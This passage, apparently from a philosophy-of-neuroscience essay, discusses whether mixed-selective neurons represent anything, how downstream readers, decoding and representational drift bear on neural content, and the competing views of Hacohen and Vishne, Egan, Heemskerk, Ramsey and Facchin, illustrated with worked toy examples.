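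This is close to Shea's account, which doesn't require consumers in Millikan's sense. Burnston explains that Shea combines biological functions with causal relations to the environment and denies that later vehicles must "read" earlier ones.

One reason to drop the requirement is that the brain has few clear divisions between producers and consumers. A tail slap passes from one beaver to another, but a prefrontal cell receives signals from many areas and sends signals back to many of them. In the task with moving, coloured dots, researchers did not identify a component whose function was to use the motion signal alone. Shea can still say that the population represented motion, because its correlation with motion helps to explain how the monkey answered correctly. Downstream processing still matters on his account, but as part of how the whole system performs its task.

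### Evidence that areas read only some dimensions

If readers are selective, much of the activity in one brain area should not affect the next. In 2019, João Semedo and colleagues reported evidence of this from the primary visual cortex (V1) and the second visual area (V2) of monkeys. They proposed that the two areas interact through a "communication subspace", a small set of directions in V1's state space that relate to activity in V2. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* contrasts this with the larger "private" subspace in which V1 neurons interact with each other.

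*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* describes a way to test the idea. Researchers recorded 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2 while anaesthetised primates viewed striped patterns. They subtracted each neuron's average response to the patterns, leaving only trial-to-trial fluctuations. They then took two random samples of 37 V1 neurons to compare one sample's relationship to V2 with its relationship to the other sample. The V1 neurons were in layers that supply about 95% of the inputs to the recorded part of V2, so signals from other areas probably had little influence.

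In Semedo and colleagues' study, a few directions in V1 activity predicted the V2 fluctuations about as well as the full V1 activity did, whereas predicting other V1 neurons took more directions. The directions that mattered for V2 were not simply those along which V1 varied most, so an experimenter who studied only the latter could miss some that affect V2.

These are correlations, and V2 also sends signals back to V1. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns*, report that signals in the two directions involve different activity patterns. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested influence more directly by briefly silencing either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area influenced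 the other, but which cells it influenced changed within a tenth of a second. When a stimulus predicted a reward, the higher area's influence on V1 changed even faster and altered how V1 responded to stimuli.

A reader's effective weights may therefore change from moment to moment, even though synapses usually change more slowly. A change in gain, which multiplies a cell's response, could cause this. Suppose two cells both fire 3 spikes per second above their baselines, and a reader has weights (1, −1), so their effects cancel. If a change of context doubles the first cell's response, the reader's input rises from 0 to 6 − 3 = 3, although its weights are the same. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* models the rat's auditory and prefrontal cortex this way, with signals about context changing the gain of auditory cells and so controlling what reaches the prefrontal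 area.

If a reader's effective weights depend on context, the same firing in the auditory cortex could affect behaviour in one context and not in another. This complicates the claim that downstream readers determine what a neuron represents, because we would have to specify the context as well as the reader.

### The same information with different effects

*Linking neural population formatting to function* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2025) compared the middle temporal area (MT), which is important for perceiving motion, with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which carried the same kinds of information. Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported their direction by looking at a point on a ring. Their juice reward depended on their accuracy, but coloured parts of the ring marked where choices would earn more or less than usual. Over 41,106 choices, the monkeys followed the motion but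 were biased towards the larger rewards.

Ruff and colleagues could decode both motion and reward from MT and from the prefrontal cortex. In MT, the two tended to vary along separate directions in state space. In the prefrontal cortex, these directions overlapped, so the same activity could indicate different directions of motion under different reward conditions. Across 15 sessions with recordings from both areas, the angle between the main motion and reward directions was larger in MT. The researchers also simulated cells whose tuning to motion was fixed but whose response to reward varied at random. Some simulated populations kept motion and reward separate, while others combined them, so examining cells one at a time would not reveal the difference.

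They then trained an artificial network with one module resembling MT and another resembling the prefrontal area. When they activated units in the MT-like module, the network's choices shifted partway towards the direction those units preferred. When they activated units in the prefrontal-like module, the network chose either the dots' direction or the units' preferred direction, and almost never anything in between.

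Electrical stimulation had the same effects in the monkeys. When MT was stimulated (50 sites), the monkeys chose a direction between that of the dots and the site's preferred direction. When the prefrontal cortex was stimulated (33 sites), they chose one or the other. Reward made little difference to the effect of MT stimulation, but prefrontal stimulation had a much greater effect when the site's preferred direction matched the larger reward. Stimulation had more influence in both areas when the motion was weaker, but the difference between the areas remained.

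A natural interpretation is that stimulating MT added evidence about motion, which the monkey combined with what it saw, while stimulating the prefrontal cortex promoted a rival choice. If so, the two areas represent different things, even though both carry information about motion and reward. Ruff and colleagues conclude that being able to decode information from a population implies little about how it contributes to behaviour.

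But the experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from how each area combines motion and reward or from what its readers do. The researchers changed each area's activity, not how it combined the two, and the areas also send their signals to different places. The model has the same limitation, because its modules had different inputs and outputs. A smaller experiment suggests that something outside MT matters. When the reward no longer depended on the choice, MT stimulation occasionally produced all-or-nothing choices if the dots moved more than 150 degrees from the preferred direction. A fixed link between MT's tuning and behaviour can't explain why this happened only in the simpler task.

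Reward may also interact with MT signals more than these results suggest. Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015) found in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* that stimulating MT shifted monkeys' choices less when a larger reward was available. Their monkeys discriminated between stimuli rather than reporting a direction on a ring, so both findings may be right.

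### Why a decoder can succeed where no reader does

Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) criticised the "decoder's dictum", their name for the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The weights that best predict the experimenter's variable need not match those of any reader. If the only reader of the two cells has weights (1, 1), an experimenter can decode Y perfectly, although changing Y alone would affect nothing downstream. The experimenter may also combine cells that share no reader. A decoder can also miss information that a reader uses. For example, a reader could use the timing of spikes, which a decoder trained on average rates would miss.

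Activity may closely track a variable during a task without being used to perform the task. Pohl and colleagues mention brain areas that monitor a person's own behaviour. Such an area might carry information about whether an apple is ripe only because the person has already decided to eat it.

In 2017, Stefano Panzeri and colleagues proposed measuring "intersection information", the part of a neural response's information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. Suppose an animal must report whether a stimulus is on the left or the right. Two neural signals each indicate the correct side on 80% of trials, and their errors are independent. The animal always chooses the side that signal A indicates, and signal B has no effect on its choice.

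| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Indicates the correct side | 80% of trials | 80% of trials |
| Agrees with the animal's choice | 100% of trials | 68% of trials |
| Animal is correct when the signal is right | 100% | 80% |
| Animal is correct when the signal is wrong | 0% | 80% |

A decoder would do equally well with either signal. Signal B also matches the choice more often than chance, because signal B and the choice both tend to match the stimulus. Only the last two rows show that the animal's errors follow signal A. Similar reasoning underlies the comparison of error trials in the mouse retrosplenial cortex.

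Like other correlations with behaviour, this one can't prove that the animal uses a signal, because its choice could also affect the signal through feedback. Changing the signal directly, as researchers did with place cells, is a stronger test.

### Several readers with different uses

Most neurons have many targets, so if downstream readers determine what a neuron represents, one cell may have several contents. This seems harmless if the readers respond to different directions in state space. For example, the same two cells can represent distance for the part of the brain that controls reaching and brightness for another part.

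If two readers use the same activity differently, it is harder to say what that activity represents. Suppose some cells in a mouse fire when something moves overhead. One reader makes the mouse freeze, which helps only if the thing is a predator. Another makes it look up, which helps whatever the thing is. If a falling leaf makes the cells fire, they misrepresent it as a predator for the first reader but correctly represent it as something moving overhead for the second.

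The best reply is that content is relative to a use. On this view, the mouse was wrong to freeze and right to look up, and the same firing contributed to both. Alternatively, one condition, such as "something is moving overhead", might explain the success of both responses. The firing would then have a single content, but it would be correct when the leaf fell, and the mistake would lie in the step from movement to freezing. Researchers could choose between these descriptions by testing whether learning that leaves are harmless changes the cells' response or only the downstream reader's response to it.

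### Readers that are mixed themselves

Posani and colleagues found that distinct groups of cells become less common from sensory towards cognitive areas, so the readers of a mixed cell will often be mixed too. If a cell's content depends on the content of its readers, and theirs depends on that of their own readers, we may never settle what the cell represents.

The regress stops if we ask what the readers do rather than what they represent. Suppose the two cells with activities n₁ and n₂ project to two mixed readers, whose activities are:

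p = 3n₁ + n₂ = 2X + Y

q = n₁ + 3n₂ = 2X − Y

Neither reader is pure, but a motor neuron that adds their activity receives p + q = 4X, which depends only on the distance to the fruit. A single reader that gave each of the original cells a weight of 4 would affect the motor neuron in the same way. We can therefore ask how the original cells affect the monkey's reach without first finding a pure cell at the next stage or deciding what p and q represent.

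Real neurons have thresholds, so we can't usually reduce a chain of them to one set of weights, but we can still ask which changes in activity alter the behaviour. This approach also supports Cao's emphasis on the whole organism. But behaviour may leave it unclear what the cells represent. A monkey could reach correctly for a piece of fruit whether the cells represented the fruit's distance or the arm movement needed to grasp it. To tell which, researchers would need a second behaviour that depends on distance but not on reaching, such as choosing the nearer of two pieces of fruit by looking at it.

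### Tuning that changes while behaviour stays the same

Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice for weeks as the mice ran through a virtual maze they had already learned. The mice kept performing well, but many cells that had carried information about the task stopped doing so, while others started. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* notes that researchers once dismissed such changes as an experimental artefact.

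Drift seems to occur in several brain areas. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds* reports that mice used different place cells each time they took the same path, even under identical conditions. CRM, a mathematics research centre in Catalonia, describes auditory cells in mice that were active on one day but not several days later, although the animals still heard the sounds and behaved much as before.

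If a reader's weights stay the same while the tuning of its inputs drifts, its output should change, and so should the animal's behaviour, unless the drift lies in directions that don't affect the reader. If the two cells' activities change from (4, 2) to (5, 1), the total is still 6, so the monkey's reach doesn't change. In a population of 100 cells with ten independent readers, only 10% of the squared length of a random drift would, on average, lie in directions that affect the readers. But small errors would add up over weeks, so this explains stable behaviour only if something keeps the drift out of those directions or corrects its effects.

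A better reply is that the readers may change along with the cells. Feedback from the animal's successes and failures could adjust the readers' weights as the tuning drifts. The population would then keep guiding the same behaviour, even though a decoder trained in the first week might fail in the fifth. A third possibility is that readers rely on a property of the activity that drifts less. Rice University's *Rhythm beats volume* describes evidence that brain rhythms help keep visual perception steady while individual responses change.

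It isn't yet clear how much each of these contributes. The Simons Foundation (2023) reports that a model from the Flatiron Institute and Harvard shows how drift could arise, but a theory of content also has to account for what happens to the readers. If they do adjust, a theory based on use allows that the population kept its content while individual cells changed theirs. A cell would then represent the same thing only for a certain period, and a label that researchers gave it could be wrong a month later.

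## Can one neural population have several contents without an interpreter?

If readers determine content, a population with several readers may have several contents. Hacohen and Vishne argue that natural facts alone can't give a population several contents, and that what such a population represents depends partly on the researchers who study it. Naturalistic theories instead try to explain content by functions, causes or structure, so that neurons would represent what they do even if nobody studied them. Theories that give researchers' aims a role are called pragmatic.

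### The argument

Hacohen and Vishne's reasoning has six steps:

1. Neuroscientists attribute several contents to a single population state.
2. To represent X is to represent only X.
3. So a state can represent both X and Y only if it represents X relative to one factor and Y relative to another.
4. Nature may supply both factors, but it doesn't single out either of them.
5. Researchers can single one out by focusing on it.
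6. So the researchers' focus is part of what gives the state each of its contents.

Their main example for the first step is the prefrontal population in the task with moving, coloured dots. The population's activity varied with motion along one direction in state space and with colour along another.

Hacohen and Vishne explain the second and third steps by comparing representation to marriage. In most countries, a person can be legally married to only one person at a time, though they can have many friends. A person could still have two spouses if one country recognised only the first marriage and another recognised only the second. If the two countries merged and kept the rule, the person would be married to neither. They think representation is exclusive in the same way, because a neuron that represents red is in error if it fires strongly at anything that isn't red. Its content therefore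 settles how it relates to everything else as well as to red things.

The rule allows complex contents. Hacohen and Vishne accept that a state can represent "red or moving left", and that a frog's visual system might represent some disjunction of flies, food and small dark moving objects. But such a state represents only the disjunction, so treating the dots population this way would give it one content, not two.

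The fourth step argues against naturalistic theories, which could say that the population represents motion relative to one biological function and colour relative to another. Hacohen and Vishne reply that "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations", meaning that both functions are present together and someone has to consider one while ignoring the other. They add that tracing the functions to separate processes of natural selection, or to separate effects on downstream cells, wouldn't help, because someone would still have to choose between the processes or effects.

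Researchers therefore have a modest role. They don't invent the functions or the coding dimensions, and they can't make a population represent something it doesn't track. This conclusion applies only to the representations that neuroscientists posit, and leaves open whether people's thoughts depend on an interpreter.

### Is representation exclusive?

One objection to the second step, which doesn't come from a published critic, is that the facts about error support only a weaker conclusion. A state that represents red is wrong about colour when nothing red is present, but it could still be right about something else. These facts show that "red" and "red or moving left" are different contents, but not that one state can't have both.

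A single content can also have parts. A point on a nautical chart gives both the latitude and the longitude of a ship, without anyone having to focus on one of them. If the navigator marks the point too far north, the latitude is wrong but the longitude is still right. Similarly, when the activities of Hacohen and Vishne's two cells are 4 and 2, the pair can be understood as having the single content "X is 6 and Y is 2".

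Hacohen and Vishne hold that a state representing a conjunction doesn't represent either half of it, so they might reply that the misplaced point is simply wrong. But a false conjunction can have a true part. For example, someone who says "It's Tuesday and it's raining" on a dry Tuesday is right about the day.

Structured content requires that its parts correspond to something in the vehicle. Moving the point north changes only the latitude, and raising both cells' activity equally changes only X. An AND cell that fires only for red things moving left has no separate parts for redness and leftward motion, so structured content suits a population with separate coding dimensions better than such a cell.

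The first step is also open to doubt. Hacohen and Vishne treat the firing rates of the whole population as one vehicle. If the position along each coding dimension is a separate vehicle, the dots population has two vehicles with one content each, and exclusivity causes no difficulty.

### Does someone have to choose?

Even if representation is exclusive, the fourth step seems to require too much of nature. This objection isn't from the literature either. A hill can be both north of one village and south of another, even if nobody has ever looked at it. Similarly, a population could represent distance for one reader and brightness for another without anyone choosing between them.

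The marriage example supports this objection. Each marriage is valid because of one country's laws, and it stays valid when people think about both countries. It would lapse if the countries merged, but two readers in one brain don't merge just because both exist.

Hacohen and Vishne could answer that we still have to pick a village before we can call the hill "north". Our description depends on that choice, but the hill's position doesn't. Their argument does count against the idea, which they attribute to naturalists, that content is intrinsic to the vehicle. Content relative to a reader isn't intrinsic, but it can still be independent of researchers.

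This defence of naturalism needs evidence that the readers exist, and we lack that evidence for motion and colour in the dots task. The contents might instead depend on which version of the task the monkeys were doing, since they used motion in one and colour in the other.

Hacohen and Vishne also consider the objection that their conclusion applies only to states with several contents. They reply that such states are becoming the norm as neuroscientists study populations, and that a single account of representation should cover every case. A single account would be preferable, but if treating content as relative to readers works, that account could be naturalistic.

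### Egan and Cao on pragmatic content

Frances Egan reaches a pragmatic view without assuming that representation is exclusive. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she uses Shadmehr and Wise's model of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the position of a target, such as a cup. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup is at (5, 5), the movement needed is (3, 4). A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. The inputs and outputs have "mathematical content", which here consists of vectors, and also "cognitive content", such as the positions of the hand and the cup.

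Egan argues that the theory proper includes the mathematical content but not the cognitive content, which is only an informal gloss. The theory also includes the steps of the computation, the structures that carry them out, and facts about what those structures correlate with in the animal's normal environment. Together these explain why the animal succeeds.

Two examples support this view. In a comment on her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says a theorist might interpret a state in a frog's brain as meaning "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey. The second example is a thought experiment in which a visual mechanism tracks the edges of objects, while an exact physical copy in a world where light behaves differently tracks shadows. Both perform the same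 computation, so Egan concludes that what they represent isn't essential to them.

On this account, a mechanism that responds to a shadow as if it were an edge misrepresents the shadow only relative to the task of seeing objects. The computation itself may have run as usual.

Critics have attacked both parts of Egan's account. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that their content depends on our interests. Orlandi holds that some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works and where it is. This objection also bears on Hacohen and Vishne's fourth step, since it suggests that the surrounding system can favour one content without a researcher's help. Facchin (2021), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical contents are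 neither determinate nor naturalistic. Egan can accept much of this, because she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. She holds that the mathematical description is justified because it captures how the states cause one another.

A third criticism, from Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, is especially relevant to mixed populations. They argue that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a supposed content, so content can't be a mere gloss. For example, researchers found the motion dimension in the dots population by looking for activity that varied with motion. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the variables in an experiment help to determine content but aren't content themselves. She seems right on this narrow point, because a researcher can find the direction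 along which activity varies with motion before deciding what would count as an error.

Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's position will collapse into either realism or pragmatism about both vehicles and contents. They cite Rosa Cao's 2022 paper *Putting Representations to Use* as an example of the latter, and Hacohen and Vishne also class it as pragmatic. If vehicles also depend on researchers' purposes, there may be no answer independent of those purposes to whether motion has its own vehicle in the dots population or shares one with colour.

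In workshop slides from the same year, *What are representations for?*, Cao separates a person's thoughts and experiences from the patterns of neural activity that neuroscientists call representations. She asks whether "representation" might be shorthand for complicated combinations of physical states. "This population represents leftward motion" could then stand for a long list of firing patterns that occur when dots move left. Such shorthand would be useful, but we couldn't tell from it alone when the population misrepresented the motion.

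### A defence of content as explanatory

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Heemskerk defends a realist view. He accepts Egan's two conditions for content to belong to the theory proper. The content must be essential, meaning that scientists distinguish states partly by their contents and that a change of content changes the system itself. It must also be naturalistic, meaning that something other than the scientists' convenience determines it.

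His central example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques. They marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and reduced the differences in shape to 25 numbers, the first of which combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 numbers described appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They modelled each cell's response as a dot product, multiplying each of a face's 50 numbers by a weight for that cell and adding the results.

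Suppose, for simplicity, that two numbers describe a face's shape and two describe its appearance, and one face has the values (2, 1, 3, 1). Each cell computes the dot product of these values and its own weights. A cell with weights (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 4 and depends only on shape, while a cell with weights (0, 0, 1, 2) gives 5 and depends only on appearance. Chang and Tsao found that shape cells were more common in one set of face-selective areas and appearance cells in another, though each kind occurred in both. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished the two kinds by content, because the mathematical function was the same.

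Egan could say that the functions differ, because the weights do. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains the weights, which come from how the cells respond to faces. But Egan could treat those responses as another correlation between neural activity and an experimental variable, as she did in answering Mace and Roskies. Heemskerk therefore needs a reason to think the cells do more than correlate with shape.

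Heemskerk limits content to what the brain itself can detect and decode. In a simplified version of his example, a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but every downstream cell treats any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could tell the colours apart from the neuron's firing, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so their difference isn't part of the content. This limit doesn't always leave a single content, but Heemskerk asks only that content be determinate enough to explain the ability in question.

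The limit is a good answer to the claim that only researchers' interests narrow down content, but whether it makes content essential is less clear. Heemskerk imagines that faces lose their distinctive shapes and emit distinctive sounds instead, and argues that the brain would then either fail to recognise faces or have to do it differently. This changes the signals the brain receives, whereas in Egan's thought experiment the mechanism works exactly as before and only what it tracks is different. Orlandi questions whether states that share a computation must be of the same kind, and a realist would need to defend a similar point here.

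The evidence from the face cells is also incomplete. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from recorded activity, but it is still a hypothesis that the brain decodes the cells in the same way, as Heemskerk acknowledges.

His example also suggests that a typical mixed cell might represent a particular combination of facial measurements that no ordinary word describes, since the face cells responded to 6.1 of the 50 dimensions on average. Heemskerk regards "face" as a gloss in this study, because Chang and Tsao gave a technical definition of shape but not of a face.

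### Colour and motion together

Suppose the dots are mostly red and moving right, but the prefrontal activity indicates red and left. On Hacohen and Vishne's view, the population misrepresents the motion when researchers consider its motion content, and represents the colour correctly when they consider its colour content. On the alternative view, the population has one structured content, which is right about colour and wrong about motion regardless of which part researchers consider.

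Egan would explain the monkey's choice by the computation and by what the activity normally correlates with. The computation that the artificial network used to ignore motion or colour could also select between two sounds. For Egan, saying "it misrepresented the motion" would be a gloss that links the computation to the monkey's mistake.

In Heemskerk's view, the activity misrepresents the motion only if later parts of the brain can decode motion from it. He would also want a more precise description than "motion", such as the percentage of dots moving together in one direction.

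These views differ little about the facts researchers measure, so much laboratory work would continue unchanged whichever is right. They differ more on what to do when one laboratory says a population represents motion and another says it represents colour. Hacohen and Vishne can accept both descriptions, and Egan can accept both if they suit different explanations. Heemskerk would ask for evidence that the brain can decode each property. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Cao says neuroscientists can keep using "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as they don't confuse the two and claim an explanation they don't have.

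Researchers could test Heemskerk's requirement by shifting the population's activity along the colour dimension alone. If the shift changed the monkey's judgements of colour, that would be evidence that later areas use the colour information. They would need to try it in both versions of the task, because a shift that has no effect when the monkey judges motion might still have one when it judges colour.

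## Are mixed-selective neurons representations at all?

Hacohen and Vishne, Egan, and Heemskerk disagree about where a neural population's content comes from, but all accept that neuroscientists can say the population represents something. William Ramsey thinks neuroscientists say this too readily. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that a state that responds reliably to a stimulus and affects other states may only relay a signal rather than represent the stimulus.

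### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book, Ramsey introduces what he calls the job description challenge. Someone who calls a brain state a representation must explain what the state does that makes it one, and how its content is relevant to what it does. Ramsey compares this to a biologist who calls something a pump and has to explain how it moves material from one place to another, because something that only absorbs a chemical is a sponge.

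A theory of content doesn't answer this challenge. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. But people's use of the needle to find their way is what makes it a representation, and someone could understand the dependence without knowing about that use.

No one inside the brain reads the needle, so a theory has to describe in physical terms how a representation is used. If the description is too broad, almost everything counts as a representation, a problem Ramsey calls "pan-representationalism".

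Some bacteria can't live in oxygen-rich water. They contain magnetosomes, iron deposits that indicate the direction of magnetic north and therefore of deeper water with less oxygen. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the magnetosomes represent the direction of this water, because natural selection connected them to the bacteria's propulsion system for the information they carry. Ramsey (2003), in a paper on receptors that Salay (2011) quotes at length in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, replies that selection needed only the reliable physical link. He argues that the magnetosomes mediate between the water and the bacteria's movement, but the flagella that propel the bacteria don't use them as a source of information about the water.

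Ramsey also argues, according to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* (2018), that if edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex represented edges just because edges reliably cause them to fire, then a gun's firing pin would represent the state of the trigger, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Akagi agrees that these conclusions are absurd, but thinks scientists attribute representations only to systems they regard as organisms, which excludes guns and iron. However, organisms also contain parts that only relay signals, so this restriction doesn't show that a neuron does anything more.

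In *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey argues that feature-detecting neurons fail the challenge and that calling them representations adds nothing useful to a theory. The theories may still be correct once researchers redescribe the neurons as relays. Salay goes further, arguing that nothing could justify calling a neuron a detector, because being a detector is a role in a larger system, like being a worker ant. But an individual ant can be a worker because of its place in a colony, so her example seems to suggest that a neuron could be a detector because of its place in a brain.

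Ramsey does accept some representations, including the parts of an inner model. He illustrates these with driverless cars on an S-shaped road. In one car, a rod turns the steering wheel the opposite way when it is pushed inwards. In another, a rudder moves along a groove and the front wheels turn to match the rudder's direction. The groove works like a map of the road, whereas the rod is a relay. Ramsey also accepts the inputs and outputs of the smaller computations that make up a larger one. For example, if the brain multiplied two numbers on the way to solving a problem, something in it would have to stand for the product.

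### A mixed cell as an intermediate term

When a monkey must judge whether two pictures go together, a readout can solve the task by computing X + Y − 2XY. The XY cell fires only when picture Q precedes picture Q′. A sceptic can treat this cell as an intermediate term in the sum that makes matching pairs separable from mismatched ones without representing anything.

The sceptic's best evidence is that a cell with no obvious meaning would work just as well as the XY cell. Suppose an irregular cell, R, replaces the XY cell and fires at the following rates, in spikes per second.

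| Pictures | X | Y | XY cell's term | R | R − X + 2Y − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, P′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Q, P′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| P, Q′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Q, Q′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The new readout in the last column separates the pairs perfectly, so the monkey would behave the same way with either cell. Yet nobody would say that R represents Q followed by Q′. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues removed place-like units, a new decoder could estimate position almost as well without them.

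If the brain computes the conjunction as a separate step, there is a good case that the XY cell is a kind of representation Ramsey accepts, because it carries the output of a multiplication. But the sum also works with R, where no such step occurs, so we can't infer from the monkey's success alone that its brain uses conjunctions.

The defender might instead cite errors as evidence of representation. If the XY cell fires by mistake after Q and P′, the readout falls from 1 to −1 and the monkey treats the pair as matching, which looks like misrepresentation. But if R's rate drops from 7 to 4 after the same pair, its readout falls from 3 to 0 and the monkey makes the same mistake. Any link in a causal chain can fail, as when a jammed firing pin stops a gun from working, so the defender needs to show that the XY cell's failure is a mistake about the pictures.

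### A conjunction that the task uses

The two cells would play different roles in a task that depends on the conjunction. Suppose the monkey gets juice for pressing a lever after Q and Q′, but not after any other pair. The XY cell could control the lever alone, and pressing would bring juice because Q and then Q′ had appeared. With R, a reader would have to compute something like 3 + 4X + Y − R, which is 6 after Q and Q′ and 0 after the other pairs. The reader would use the result of this calculation, and R's own irregular pattern would matter only as one input to it.

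Ramsey could still say that the XY cell, like the magnetosomes, is a relay, in this case between the pictures and the lever. This would be less convincing if the conjunction had a second use. Ward (2026) holds that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours.

For example, Q and Q′ might also predict where food will be hidden. The monkey would press the lever if thirsty and search for food if hungry. If the same firing contributed to both actions, "Q and then Q′" would identify what the monkey had got right in each case. If the cell misfired, the monkey might press the lever and get nothing, or search an empty place. A single mistake about the pictures would explain both failures, whereas treating the cell as a relay to the lever would explain only the failed lever press.

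The prefrontal recordings by Wójcik and colleagues are a partial real example. Early in learning, the neurons resembled random mixtures, and later they mainly tracked the XOR of colour and shape that predicted the reward. A decoder could identify the XOR at both stages, so decoding doesn't distinguish a combination that the task uses from an irregular mixture. The later responses also transferred to new colours, which does distinguish the two, because an arbitrary mixture of blue, green and two shapes gives no reason to expect a particular response to pink or khaki.

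The case for representation is therefore stronger for the later cells than for the early ones. Transfer alone doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge, however, because a relay could also respond to a broad class of stimuli. Researchers could test whether stimulating the later cells makes the monkeys act in more than one way as if a reward were coming, such as by continuing to look at the screen and by choosing to wait for juice.

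### Is exploiting a correlation enough?

Shea's account requires less than Ramsey's, since a correlation can be enough if the system exploits it to perform a task. According to Burnston, Shea accepts that even learning during an experiment can give the system the function of performing that task.

Shea could say that this explains something a description of relays leaves out. If someone moved the bacteria to a place where magnetic north led towards oxygen, their magnetosomes and flagella would work as before, but the bacteria would die. To explain why they survive in one place and not the other, we have to mention the correlation between magnetic north and safe water. Ramsey could agree about the correlation and still ask why it makes the magnetosomes representations, since a purely causal explanation can mention it too. The dispute is therefore about whether helping to explain success in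 this way is enough to make something a representation.

On Shea's account, even R might have some content. When all four pairs are equally common, R fires at an average of 5.5 spikes per second after mismatched pairs and 2.5 after matching ones. If a cell gives the readout the interaction it needs, its firing must correlate with whether the pictures match, because the interaction is twice the difference between the cell's average rates for matching and mismatched pairs. R's exploitable correlation may therefore be with a mismatch, although its pattern across the four pairs looks meaningless.

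The same reasoning makes the XY cell's content less certain. The cell fires after half of the matching pairs and none of the mismatched ones, so it correlates both with a match and with Q followed by Q′. To apply Shea's account, we would have to decide which correlation explains the monkey's success. The conjunction is the natural choice in the lever task, but in the matching task the readout might use the cell as incomplete evidence of a match.

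### Do inner models pass the test?

Some philosophers accept Ramsey's standard but doubt that it separates relays from the inner models he counts as representations. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that the standard would exclude those models too. As *Neural Representations Unobserved* explains his argument, a detector can mirror the structure of what it detects. Each height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to a temperature, and greater heights to higher temperatures. A system that relies on the thermometer will also do better if this correspondence is accurate. So if a model is a representation because its structure guides action, a detector seems to be one too, and if detectors are mere relays, models may be as well.

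Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro conclude, more mildly, that detectors and models differ only in degree. This suggests that the XY cell is close to the relay end of the range, because two firing rates can mirror very little structure. A population whose responses distinguish 24 conditions could mirror much more, but it would have to do so in a way that affects behaviour, because many distinguishable responses don't by themselves make a useful model.

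Facchin argued in 2021 that inner models fail the job description challenge, because some detectors satisfy even a demanding account of what models do. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, he now holds that detectors can't be models, because their correspondence with the world depends on timing. If an "Aniston cell" fires while Jennifer Aniston is absent, it no longer tracks her presence, yet using such cells in memory or planning can help a person succeed. He also points out that a thermometer mirrors temperatures only through its whole range of heights, not through any single height.

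His point about single states counts against treating one burst of firing as a model. His argument about timing is less persuasive, because a remembered sequence can preserve the order and spacing of past events even though it occurs later. In any case, Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, distinguishes several ways to understand such models and argues that it is unclear whether any of them can answer Ramsey's kind of scepticism, as its opponents expect.

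### Facchin's dilemma

Facchin mainly argues against the view that cognitive neuroscience explains behaviour by describing mechanisms that have neural representations as working parts. If that view is right, researchers should be able to observe the representations, and the contents of those representations should affect what the mechanisms do. Facchin thinks only map-like or model-like representations could meet this standard, because their physical structure determines what they represent. He argues that nobody has observed any in the brain. He concludes that neuroscientists must either give up representations as parts of the brain's mechanisms or treat talk of them as a convenient description, and so give up the idea that these explanations describe real components.

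Mixed selectivity is central to his case. Each part of a map should stand for one part of the territory, but most neurons respond to several things. He notes that during development after birth, more sites in the primary motor cortex become linked with several limbs, while control of movement improves. If behaviour depended on a neat correspondence between parts of the cortex and parts of the body, it should get worse as this happens.

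Facchin also argues that no choice of content solves the problem. If a cell that responds to A and to B represents only one of them, nothing about its structure determines which one. If it represents A and B together, it misrepresents whenever only A is present, even if the animal acts successfully on A. If it represents "A or B", it has the familiar problem that almost any response can count as correct. The objection to conjunctive content applies to cells that respond to either condition alone, as most linear mixed cells do, but not to the XY cell, which fires only when both of its conditions hold.

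The dilemma is weaker if the parts of a map can be positions along coding dimensions. If two cells each respond to both distance and brightness, their summed activity can still correspond only to distance. Facchin excludes "unnatural" ways of dividing up a vehicle because the brain probably doesn't use them, but a circuit that adds the two cells' activity does use this one. He also denies that responses at different times can be parts of one vehicle, but the sum exists at a single moment. Experiments would have to show whether any real population meets his other conditions, such as guiding action when its target is absent.

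### What each answer costs

Someone who denies that any mixed cell has content doesn't have to say what an irregular response is about. But Ramsey's argument applies equally to a cell that responds only to edges, so anyone who relies on it can't easily claim that pure cells have content. They would also have to explain the later prefrontal cells' transfer to new colours without saying that the cells represented the colours' shared role. They could say that the colours had the same consequences and treat any further content as a gloss, as Egan does.

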